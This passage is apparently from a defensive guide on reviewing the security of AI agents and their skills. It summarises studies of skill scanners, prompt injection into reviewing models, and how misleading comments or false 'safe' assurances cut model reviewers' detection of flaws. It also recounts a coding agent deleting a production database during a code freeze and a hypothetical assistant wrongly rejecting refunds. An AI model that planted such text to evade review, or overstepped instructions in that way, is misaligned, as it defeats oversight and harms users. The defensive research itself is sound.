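| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 23% |
| Both scanners with GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with the codebook | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 4% |

With model analysis, one scanner caught 15% of the loosening directives and the other caught 46%. Even together, they did little better than the search patterns. In most configurations, about a quarter of the flags were on guardrails. For example, SkillSpector's rule against excessive agency flagged "do not auto-approve", so a developer who deleted every flagged line would make the agent less safe.

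GPT-5.4 did much better with the codebook's questions than with the scanners' questions about threats, which shows that it could recognise many of the loosening directives when asked about them. The result doesn't show that the scanners are bad at finding attacks, since Cisco and NVIDIA did not design them for this task and a loosening directive usually isn't malicious.

The tasks differed as well as the wording. With the codebook, the model classified individual lines that the researchers had already selected, whereas the scanners examined whole skills and decided what to report. The codebook also defined the correct answers. A cleaner test would ask the model both questions about the same lines. The drop in flags on guardrails to 4% is still good evidence for the codebook, because one of its questions is about the direction of the change.

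*RuntimeTickets* (2026) also found weaknesses in the scanners, using pairs of skills, one harmless and one containing an attack. Cisco's scanner let through every attack that suppressed a safeguard. SkillSpector missed only one of these but blocked 47.2% to 87.5% of the harmless skills, depending on the type of harm tested.

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) ran the same skill scanner and audit instructions with different models and found that their false-alarm rates varied. The shop should therefore test its model and its questions together. For the parcel skill, it could also ask whether any instruction lets the assistant act with less human control, and in what circumstances.

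### Three detectors on 67,453 skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three detectors on the skills in ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw agents. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines. A rule-based scanner searches for suspicious code and text. SkillSpector assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it declares. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were partly studying their own products.

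At least one of the three detectors flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one detector. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Any two detectors both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

The detectors' different flag rates partly explain their low overlap. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills and VirusTotal 7.7%, so their overlap could have been at most about 16%, even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did. But VirusTotal and the rule-based scanner flagged similar numbers of skills and still overlapped on only 6.5%.

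ClawHub also gives each skill a final verdict from a model that receives the detectors' results and other information, such as the skill's origin. The table shows the share of skills each detector flagged.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Rule-based scanner | SkillSpector | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
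| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

These verdicts are automated and depend partly on the detectors, so they can't show which detector is right, but they suggest that the detectors find different problems. Antivirus engines look for known malware in a skill's files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that could make an agent dangerous. Requiring two detectors to agree would have caught at most 34 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict.

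A warning can also be accurate without being a reason to reject a skill. One skill uses the user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. It openly describes what it does, and ClawHub rated it clean, but SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. Koc and colleagues see such warnings as describing what the user is accepting.

A clean verdict also leaves questions open, because a skill can be free of malware and still break an operator's rules. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined 29,257 ClawHub skills that all three scanners and the final judge had rated clean. It found 705 that instruct the agent to do something many operators forbid without supervision, such as accessing credentials. One publisher accounted for 506 of them, so the total overstates how widespread the practice is.

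### What the surrounding repository explains

Many skills are part of a larger software project, which can explain why they need certain powers. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (*Context Matters*, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and found that the share flagged as malicious ranged from 6.0% on one marketplace to 46.8% on another. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 of these skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

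The researchers then looked more closely at skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based scanner considered risky:

1. They found 8,153 combinations of a flagged skill and a GitHub repository, and randomly sampled 3,000. They could download the repositories for 2,887.
2. A model compared each skill with the project's description and up to three of its files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious.
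3. The researchers combined this assessment with the project's age, activity, size and popularity to produce a context score.

Only 15 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious. In about 72% of cases, the skill's subject matched the project at least moderately well. For example, a repository of code for the courier's service would help explain why the parcel skill needs the courier's key.

The result is strong evidence that scanners raise many alarms they could avoid by looking at the whole project. It doesn't prove that the other 2,872 combinations were safe, because the model saw only part of each project and an attacker could build a harmless-looking repository around a malicious skill. Two researchers checked a random sample of 20 repositories and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign. This supports the general finding, but the sample is too small to rule out rare attacks.

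A repository can also change owners. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over by registering the former owner's account name. Marketplaces still directed users to skills in them, so the shop should install a fixed copy of the version it reviewed.

### SkillSecurer's 87 findings on ordinary skills

The scanner in *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a checklist. A model reads the whole skill, considers its purpose and quotes the text that supports each finding. Software then discards any finding whose quotation is not in the skill.

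Mecca and colleagues tested it on 345 skills with planted attacks, 180 they generated and 165 from an existing benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5, it identified every planted attack. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, it found 91.7% of the attacks in the generated skills and 97.0% of those in the benchmark skills. They had chosen Sonnet 5 because it performed best on the benchmark skills, so its perfect score on them may slightly overstate its accuracy.

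The benchmark required a scanner to identify the planted text, which is stricter than flagging the skill for any reason. Cisco's scanner, also using Sonnet 5, flagged all 165 benchmark skills but identified the actual attack in only about 79% of them. For the rest, a developer who fixed the reported problems could have left the attack in place.

To see how SkillSecurer would treat ordinary skills, Mecca and colleagues ran it on 130 that were probably benign. It flagged 45 of them and reported 87 findings. Three reviewers examined each finding, and a majority confirmed 74 and rejected 13. The confirmed findings were weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, most often involving excessive privileges or misuse of credentials, and none appeared to be a deliberate attack.

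The false-alarm rate therefore depends on the question. If the question is whether a skill is malicious, SkillSecurer raised false alarms on 45 of 130 skills (34.6%). If the question is whether a skill has a weakness, 13 of 87 findings (14.9%) were wrong. Mecca and colleagues compare the lower figure with false-alarm rates of 42.4% to 84.0% for other scanners. Those rates appear to count skills, not findings, so 34.6% would be the fairer comparison.

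Six of the 13 rejected findings concerned tool misuse. Such reports often involved steps that shared saved information, deletions the user had requested, or calls to outside services. The quoted text showed that the skill did something powerful, but not that an attacker could abuse it.

The same thing happened in a larger sample of 954 popular skills. Reviewers confirmed 84 of 100 findings, and most of the rejected ones depended on an attacker controlling an input or a later step, which nothing in the skill established. A scanner from the security company Snyk flagged 263 of these skills for exposure to outside content, even when reading that content was the skill's purpose, as it would be for a skill that summarises web pages.

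*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a collection in which 11 skills had critical findings, eight of which openly listed a credential they needed. The collection's maintainers treat a skill that reads its own key to call its own service as a known false alarm. In *SkillsMetric* (2026), the highest-scoring of 138,133 skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which naturally contain dangerous-looking commands and file paths.

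Ordinary skills can still be exploited. Mecca and colleagues chose five flagged skills and placed hostile text in the tickets, web pages and other material the skills were meant to read. They ran each skill with six models, and the attack succeeded in 13 of the 30 runs. A reviewer should therefore ask who controls the input and whether the task needs the operation, rather than dismiss a finding because the skill's author seems honest.

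### When malicious skills are rare

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if few of the skills it checks are malicious. In an invented example, a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 20 are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

- Malicious skills flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- Harmless skills flagged: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499
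- Precision: 18 ÷ (18 + 499) = 3.5%

A reviewer would have to read about 29 flagged skills to find each malicious one. On a test set of 500 malicious and 500 harmless skills, the same scanner would flag 450 of the malicious skills and 25 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. A high score on a balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on a registry. The scanner would have to reduce its false-alarm rate to about 0.18% for half of its flags on the registry to be correct.

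Real false-alarm rates are often much higher than 5%. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner flagged 33 of 60 benign skills, and 40 with a small language model added. In *SkillGate* (2026), false-alarm rates on 1,500 benign files ranged from about 1% to 50%, depending on the tool.

A large study of real skills found a ratio close to the invented one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, using a model to help assess the written instructions. They flagged 4,287 and ran each in an isolated environment with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of all the flagged skills. They did not run the skills they hadn't flagged, so they may have missed some malicious ones.

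Lowering the threshold for flagging a skill catches more attacks but can also cause many more false alarms. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) gave several models a definition of malicious behavior and had them estimate the probability that each skill was malicious. At the normal threshold, GPT-5.5 caught 72.1% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of benign ones. With the threshold low enough to catch 99% of malicious skills, it flagged 91.1% of benign ones. The models tended to give the same few probabilities, which left little room to adjust the threshold finely.

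A runtime test can narrow the list, as it did for Liu and colleagues. *SkillSentry* (2026) tests whether a suspicious effect still occurs with the skill turned off, and whether the skill could do its advertised job without causing it. The shop could run the parcel skill with a fake courier key. If the key goes only to the courier, the warning probably has an innocent explanation. If it also goes somewhere else, the shop should reject the skill. A clean run is weaker evidence than a leak, because a malicious skill might wait for a particular date or request before acting.

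## Protecting the review from the material it reads

A model that reviews the support assistant also reads text from strangers. The shop's engineers might give it sample emails, log extracts and code copied from public projects, any of which could contain planted instructions. The reviewing model therefore needs its own security review, covering the same three questions about untrusted text, tools and private data.

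Microsoft (2026) describes agents that review proposed code changes. They read each change along with its title, description and comments, then post feedback. In some configurations, the same agent can also edit files and create commits, so someone who can only propose a change may be able to influence an agent that can write to the project.

The reviewer's report can be sensitive too. Anthropic warns that a review its security plugin posts in a public repository can reveal a vulnerability that attackers could still use.

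### Limiting what the reviewing model can do

The first protection is to give the model read-only tools. Anthropic's `/security-review` command lists ten allowed tools: five Git commands that show changes and project details, four tools for reading and searching files, and one for starting sub-tasks. However, one of the Git commands, `git remote show`, normally contacts the server that hosts the repository, so a read-only tool can still use the network. In some agents, such a list approves tools in advance without blocking the others. An engineer can check whether other tools are blocked by asking the model to edit a harmless file.

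The review should also run without secrets it doesn't need. The model can check whether the payment key has a refund limit by reading the key's settings, without seeing the key itself. The review does need some way to reach the model provider, and Anthropic recommends creating a separate credential for its plugin's GitHub job. For its cloud sessions, Anthropic handles authentication through a proxy and keeps only a limited-scope credential inside the sandbox. The shop should replace the names and addresses in its sample emails with invented ones.

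The reviewing agent should have only the network access the review requires, which may be just the model provider. Anthropic notes that any sandbox with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read. It also explains that both the network and the file system need restrictions, because a compromised agent could send out private keys over an unrestricted network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

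Trail of Bits' *Claude Code in a devcontainer* provides an isolated environment for security audits and untrusted repositories, where the agent can work without approval prompts at less risk to the host computer. An engineer should check what such an environment isolates. For example, the sandbox for shell commands in Anthropic's coding assistant doesn't cover the assistant's file tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points), which Anthropic says still run directly on the host. An agent with write access to the project folder can also change the code it is reviewing, so a read-only copy is safer.

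The reviewed repository may contain settings for the reviewing agent. When a developer runs Anthropic's plugin from the shell, the plugin ignores the repository's settings and hooks. This is useful for an untrusted project, but Anthropic notes that it also disables any rules in those settings that deny the agent access.

Fetched files need their own rule because an agent might try to run one to see what it does. Trail of Bits' auditor for GitHub workflows can download files from someone else's repository, and its instructions are to treat them as data, never as code. The agent may use the shell only to fetch the files and diagnose login problems. It must not pass the files' contents to an interpreter, insert them into a command, or save them to a file and run it. These rules are still text in a prompt, so an engineer should also enforce them through the agent's permissions.

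Finally, a person should decide what to do with the result. Anthropic's plugin can write patches, but Anthropic leaves applying them to developers. Its GitHub job can also block a change from merging. Blocking a change because of a finding is fairly safe, since somebody will probably investigate. Automatically approving one after a clean report is riskier, because planted text could have caused that report.

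### Which contributions to review automatically

In its guide to the automatic version of `/security-review`, Anthropic says the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests, GitHub's name for proposed changes. Anthropic recommends a setting that requires a maintainer's approval before workflows run for outside contributors.

The newer plugin has a similar restriction. Anthropic advises teams to use its GitHub job only if they trust everyone who can push code to the repository. Anyone who adds to a pull request can steer the scan, make it run their code and use the job's credential for model requests. By default, the job fails if the change comes from a fork, a separate copy of the project that an outsider may control.

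These limits are sensible, but they exclude the changes maintainers may most want help with. A maintainer could instead review a stranger's change in an isolated environment. Isolation is worthwhile for changes from trusted contributors too, because they can accidentally pass on untrusted text, for example by adding a real customer's email as a test case.

### How surrounding text changes verdicts

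Isolation protects the shop's systems, but it doesn't make the review correct. Researchers have found that misleading text in reviewed material can make model reviewers miss real flaws. Even accurate background information can change a verdict.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same functions with different surrounding text. They varied the description of the author, the result of an earlier check and the wording of the task, using a reassuring and an alarming version of each. They measured the gap in recall between the two versions as a share of recall with a neutral prompt. The gap averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the description of the author. For a model that finds 60% of flaws with a neutral prompt, a 33.2% gap is about 20 percentage points.

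The alarming versions made models more willing to report flaws, but not better at recognising them. In tests on C and C++ code, the false-positive rate rose by almost the same amount as recall. Models also flagged vulnerable functions for the wrong reason. Verdicts generally changed more for flaws that require reasoning about what the program does than for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Many of the shop's flaws, such as a missing check on who may see a record, probably require such reasoning.

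Whoever writes the review prompt controls how the task is worded. In the C and C++ tests, stressing the benefits of correctly clearing safe code lowered recall by an average of 25 percentage points compared with a neutral prompt. Asking for violations of secure-coding guidelines raised it by 16 points, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by about 4. Anthropic's command strongly emphasises avoiding false alarms, which might also lower recall, though Shahriar and colleagues didn't test it. The shop should ask the model to look for flaws rather than confirm that the assistant is safe, and should expect to check more false alarms as a result.

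The study gave the models one function at a time and limited the explanation of each verdict to ten words. A full review gives a model more opportunity to examine the code, so the effects could be smaller there.

### Conflicting results on comments

Comments in code may have little influence on newer models. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models on 100 short samples, each with one known flaw. Misleading comments raised or lowered detection rates by at most about 5 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. This was true for the commercial models, which found 89% to 96% of the flaws without comments, and for the weaker open models.

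In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) contrast this with Wu and Nita-Rotaru's *ALIBI*, in which misleading comments did help flaws get past model reviewers. One possible reason for the difference is that Thornton wrote the comments in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep revising them. Thornton's samples were also synthetic, and conventional scanners could detect every flaw in them, so those flaws may have been easier to find than the ones in a real project.

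As Liu and Gao report, *ALIBI* found that separating code from comments the model can't verify protects the review better than telling the model to distrust them. But removing every comment may go too far. When Thornton did this, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, perhaps because helpful explanations were lost too. Reviewing the code both with and without comments, then combining the findings, gave an overall detection rate of 96.1%, compared with 93.2% when the models saw only code without comments.

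An instruction to distrust comments can still help. In Thornton's tests, models missed 14 flaws only when misleading comments were present, and the instruction reduced that number to 4. These numbers are small, so the shop could include the instruction but shouldn't depend on it. The shop could keep comments that explain a calculation. If a comment says another system has already checked the customer's address, the shop could remove it and put the claim on a separate list to check.

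### Trust in reports of safety

Earlier scan results can also mislead a model. Liu and Gao studied this in October 2026 using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version. They wrote a program that lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect each one and any missing protection. They gave the program's output to eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, and collected 16,572 verdicts.

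Some notes were true. Others falsely stated that a vulnerable function had the necessary check, or that a repaired function lacked it. Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true ones about the same operations to separate the effect of false information from the effect of having notes at all. The table gives the results for one model, deepseek-chat.

| False note | Function | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with false notes |
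|---|---|---|---|
| The check exists | Vulnerable | 75% | 64% |
| The check is missing | Repaired | 67% | 79% |

The false alarm helped because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it, whereas a false assurance gave it a reason to stop searching. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, and false assurances significantly reduced four models' detection of real flaws, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration.

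Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, so accuracy can hide how much they trust the notes. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after a false assurance − shift towards "vulnerable" after a false alarm

Across the seven later models, the first shift averaged +0.11 and the second −0.06. The asymmetry, calculated from the unrounded shifts, was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). It was positive in six of the seven models, but its size varied.

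Models seem to miss false assurances mainly because they don't check them, not because they can't. During normal reviews, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

Changing the instructions did not reliably solve this. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions used to choose that wording, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, which could be chance. Checking the claims in a separate call and then showing the reviewing model which ones the code contradicted worked better. On new functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

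True notes improved accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Thornton had more success with scanner warnings, which raised detection to 96.9% when the prompt included an instruction to verify them. But the scanners could detect every flaw in that benchmark, so their warnings may often have given the model the answer. Thornton also didn't measure false alarms.

Liu and Gao's study tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and it gave each model only one function at a time. The size of the effect in a review of a whole agent is therefore unknown. Checking assurances at least as carefully as warnings is still reasonable.

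### Recording earlier results as claims

The shop's earlier scans and its developers' assurances can still be useful if the reviewer treats them as claims:

1. List each claim with its author, its date and the version of the system it covers.
2. Run the review without the claims and save the findings.
3. In a separate conversation, ask a model to find the line of code or setting that supports or contradicts each claim. Leave out verdicts such as "passed" or "safe".
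4. Run the review again in a new conversation, with each claim marked as confirmed, contradicted or undecided.
5. Have an engineer examine any finding that appeared in the first review but not the second.

The third and fourth steps have the best support. Liu and Gao also had a model give its own verdict before seeing any notes, but this did little to protect it from false assurances. In their development tests, asking for a verdict first and then checking separately worked less well than separate checking alone. The first review is still useful because the engineer can use it to see what changed once the model saw the claims.

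The shop's list might look like this.

| Claim | Source | Evidence to request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds over £50 need approval | Engineer's note | Payment service's settings | Contradicted: the key has no limit |
| Replies go only to verified customers | Comment in the code | Line that compares the addresses | Contradicted: no such line exists |
| `look_up_customer` is safe | Earlier scan | List of what the scan examined | Undecided: it didn't cover the database account |
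| `look_up_customer` allows SQL injection | Earlier scan | Line that builds the query | Contradicted: the query is parameterised |

Some claims reach the model without anyone adding them to the prompt. Anthropic's plugin takes into account the descriptions of trusted users and intended behavior in a project's README and security policy, so an outdated sentence in either file can have the same effect as an assurance in the prompt. The plugin can also check another scanner's findings against the code. Anthropic recommends using this feature only with lists of findings from trusted sources. It also recommends reading the rejected findings, because the plugin is more likely to reject a real flaw that the list describes in only a few words.

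## What the checklists cover and what they leave out

Many of the questions in review prompts come from published lists of threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications to compare threat-modelling methods, and STRIDE GPT and AgentLens use categories from OWASP's Agentic Top 10. A prompt based on these two lists may leave out types of flaw that neither includes.

### Two OWASP lists

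The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers risks that arise when a language model is one component of an application. In August 2026, OWASP replaced the 2025 edition with one that covers nearly the same subjects in a different order.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | An email contains instructions for the assistant |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | A reply includes another customer's address |
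| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | A software library in the assistant is malicious |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Someone corrupts the provider's training data |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | The ticket system runs code from a ticket's text |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The assistant can refund any sum |
| System prompt leakage (now hidden context exposure) | 7 | 8 | A stranger extracts the refund rules |
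| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | The search index returns text it should withhold |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | The assistant invents a returns policy |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Long attachments run up the model bill |

A prompt that refers to these risks by number should give the year. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in 2025 but means misinformation in 2026, so an old prompt could make the reviewing model look for the wrong problem.

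The new edition also checks expert opinion against recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary, reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. A practitioner vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The two differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

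Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the databases rarely recorded injections as such. Some reviewers don't class them as vulnerabilities, as the exclusions in Anthropic's command show. The low count is therefore weak evidence about how often injections succeed.

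The Agentic Top 10 applies when the model can take actions with tools and has memory that lasts between sessions. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025, after more than a year of work and contributions from over 100 researchers, practitioners and organisations. Invicti notes that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other.

### Ten agentic categories and three questions

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for classifying real incidents into each agentic category. The table shortens these rules and matches each category to the closest of the three review questions. The matches are judgement calls, since several categories relate to more than one question.

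| Category | What it covers | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent | Trust boundaries |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool unsafely | Tool permissions |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses credentials or authority that the agent holds | Tool permissions |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A skill, MCP server, package or update is hostile or compromised | Trust boundaries |
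| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Commands run where nothing should have been executable | Trust boundaries |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects later behaviour | Trust boundaries |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents | Trust boundaries |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A fault spreads across agents, sessions or workflows | None fits well |
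| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful action | None fits well |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role | None fits well |

The three questions only partly cover the last three categories. For cascading failures, the shop's boundary table shows that a false note in memory can reach a later conversation, but not whether it would affect one customer or a thousand. The table also shows that tickets reach support staff, but whether an employee believes a false refund approval depends on their workload and habits, which the code doesn't record.

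An assistant can go rogue without any suspicious text or excess permission being involved. Suppose a shop's system prompt stresses keeping costs down, and the assistant starts rejecting valid refund requests. No data leaks, and the assistant uses only the tools it needs. To find this, someone would have to compare its decisions with the shop's refund policy.

But the agentic list has no separate category for data exposure. If the assistant copies Ms Khan's address into a ticket, the nearest match is tool misuse, which might not make a reviewer think of privacy. The list for LLM applications has a category for disclosing sensitive information, so a prompt based only on the agentic list should include that category too.

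### Standards with testable requirements

A category such as "identity and privilege abuse" names a danger but doesn't specify what a safe system looks like. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more concrete. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on agents and MCP. Requirement C9.4.3, for example, is to verify that an agent's identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule. An engineer at the shop could check this by looking up when each service last issued a new token.

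Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for high-risk settings such as critical infrastructure. The support assistant handles customers' personal data, so it belongs at Level 2. An accompanying wiki lists the threats each requirement addresses, the steps for auditing it and the evidence to collect.

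Putting all 191 requirements into one prompt would probably produce a shallow review. The shop could instead use one chapter per prompt, starting with access control, memory, agents and logging. It could skip most of the chapter on training data because it rents its model. The standard doesn't include a method for assessing risk, so the shop still has to decide which failures matter most.

The Agent Control Standard is also relevant but less useful to the shop for now. It is meant to extend OWASP's guidance to enforcing rules while an agent runs. OWASP (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation.

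The other project comes from NIST, whose *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls adapted from a general baseline. NIST lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases, and offers an annotated outline for predictive AI. Until NIST finishes the agent overlays, the shop will find more to test in AISVS.

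### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, compared 16 security and governance frameworks, including the Agentic Top 10. They scored each against 193 threats on a three-point scale:

- **1:** minimal guidance
- **2:** moderate, indirect coverage
- **3:** direct and specific mitigation

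A threat counted as covered if it scored at least 2, which meant indirect guidance. OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, but it gave direct guidance, a score of 3, on only 28 threats (14.5%). It gave indirect guidance on 98 and little or none on 67. A developer who reads only the coverage figure could easily overestimate how much practical help the list provides.

The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, which includes an agent making different plans from the same starting point, with an average of 1.23. Data leakage was next, at 1.34, and even the best framework for it, a toolkit from the US Defense Department, averaged only 1.71. The low leakage scores are another reason for a review prompt to include its own questions about data exposure, though some of the leakage threats concern graphics-processor memory or network traffic inside a data centre, which the shop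 couldn't inspect.

The paper's scores show better coverage than its abstract describes. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. But OWASP averaged 2.16 out of 3 on identity and provenance, and because the lowest possible score is 1, at least 58% of the threats in that category must have scored 2 or more.

The totals also depend heavily on how the researchers built the threat list. They had a language model propose about 1,700 candidates from a technical description of agent systems, and one certified professional reviewed the results. Three categories account for 102 of the final 193 threats, while injection accounts for only seven. Every threat counts equally, so a framework gains as much from covering an obscure timing attack as a common injection attack.

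One of the five threats that no framework covered is a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which would be hard for any framework to address specifically. The model also had to explain how each threat differed from known risks to single models. The scores are therefore more relevant to teams of agents than to the shop's single assistant.

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sets a stricter standard for its list of threats to MCP. It includes a threat only if there is documented evidence that someone has carried it out, in a laboratory or on a real system, and 38 threats met that standard. This excludes speculation, but it could also exclude an attack that nobody has tried yet.

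This kind of scoring can't show whether a framework helps reviewers find flaws. To measure that, researchers would have to give reviewers different lists and the same system with known flaws, then compare what share of the flaws they find with each list. The scores also don't reflect how likely a threat is or how much harm it would do. Nguyen and colleagues describe the threats as plausible attack routes, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

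### The Agent Incident Registry

Records of past failures provide a different way to check the lists. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including vulnerability databases, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidate records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. EchoLeak, for example, counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

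| How the case became public | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt outside a test | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or company disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Nearly half the cases of real harm had no attacker, yet many review prompts concentrate on hostile text. However, the 92 failures include some that involved physical machines and some in which a person acted on an AI system's output. The 38 failures without an attacker in which a generative AI system itself acted are closer to the shop's situation, and 34 of them caused real harm.

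The proportions reflect how cases become public, so they don't show that 87 of every 92 such failures cause harm. An agent that nearly deletes a database rarely makes the news, whereas researchers often publish a security flaw before anyone exploits it. The registry also has no count of agents that worked properly.

A few prolific publishers also influence the figures. Of the 336 records about generative systems that acted themselves, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the 75 records from one security researcher's website would raise that share to 31%. The search was in English, so it probably missed cases reported only in other languages.

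One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second reviewed them all. The reviewer could see the first person's choices, so the review doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents and could benefit if agents look dangerous. They disclose this conflict, and readers can check the sources, but the conflict may have affected which cases they included and how they classified them.

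All 451 records within OWASP's scope received at least one agentic category, and most received more than one. This shows that the categories are broad, but not that a review based on them would have prevented the incidents. No record includes information on the agents' tool access, so readers can't tell from the registry whether narrower permissions would have helped.

### Harm without an attacker

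In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to make no changes. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without approval for each one, though a user had given it the coding task.

Comparing the agent's permissions with its needs could have revealed this danger, but only if the reviewer had considered the freeze. An agent that normally needs to write to a database doesn't need that permission while changes are forbidden. Tracing hostile text would not have revealed the danger because there was no attacker, nor would tracing private data, because the data was lost rather than leaked.

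The reviewer should ask for evidence of a test write attempted during a freeze, using the agent's own credential on a copy of the database. The database should reject the write. The reviewer should also ask for the date and result of the last successful restore from a backup. At the shop, if a manager suspends refunds over Christmas, an engineer should try one on a test order and confirm that the payment service refuses it.

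Tests for prompt injection don't cover failures that happen without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases, and found that every InjecAgent case involved an attacker. An agent could resist all of these attacks and still delete a database by mistake. The researchers recommend tests that contain no hostile text and vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the conditions for recovery.

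One such test for the support assistant could have the payment service issue Ms Khan's refund but fail to send a confirmation. It would show whether the assistant then checks the order or refunds her again without checking.

### Facts that are not in the files

Some gaps exist because the reviewer has the code but not the live settings. The evidence needed depends on the service, but for the shop it could include the following.

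| Fact | What the files may show | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| What the mailbox token allows | The token's name | The mail service's list of its permissions, and a harmless request that should fail |
| How old the credentials are | A planned renewal schedule | The date each service last issued a new one |
| How long the model provider keeps prompts | An engineer's note, or nothing | The current contract and the account's retention setting |
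| Who can read the logs | A list of job roles | The log system's current list of users, including contractors |

The provider's retention period is easy to overlook because the shop's own database can look correct. If Ms Khan asks the shop to delete her data, an engineer may remove her record while old prompts containing her address remain with the provider. A reviewing model can identify from the code that prompts leave the shop, but not how long the provider stores them.

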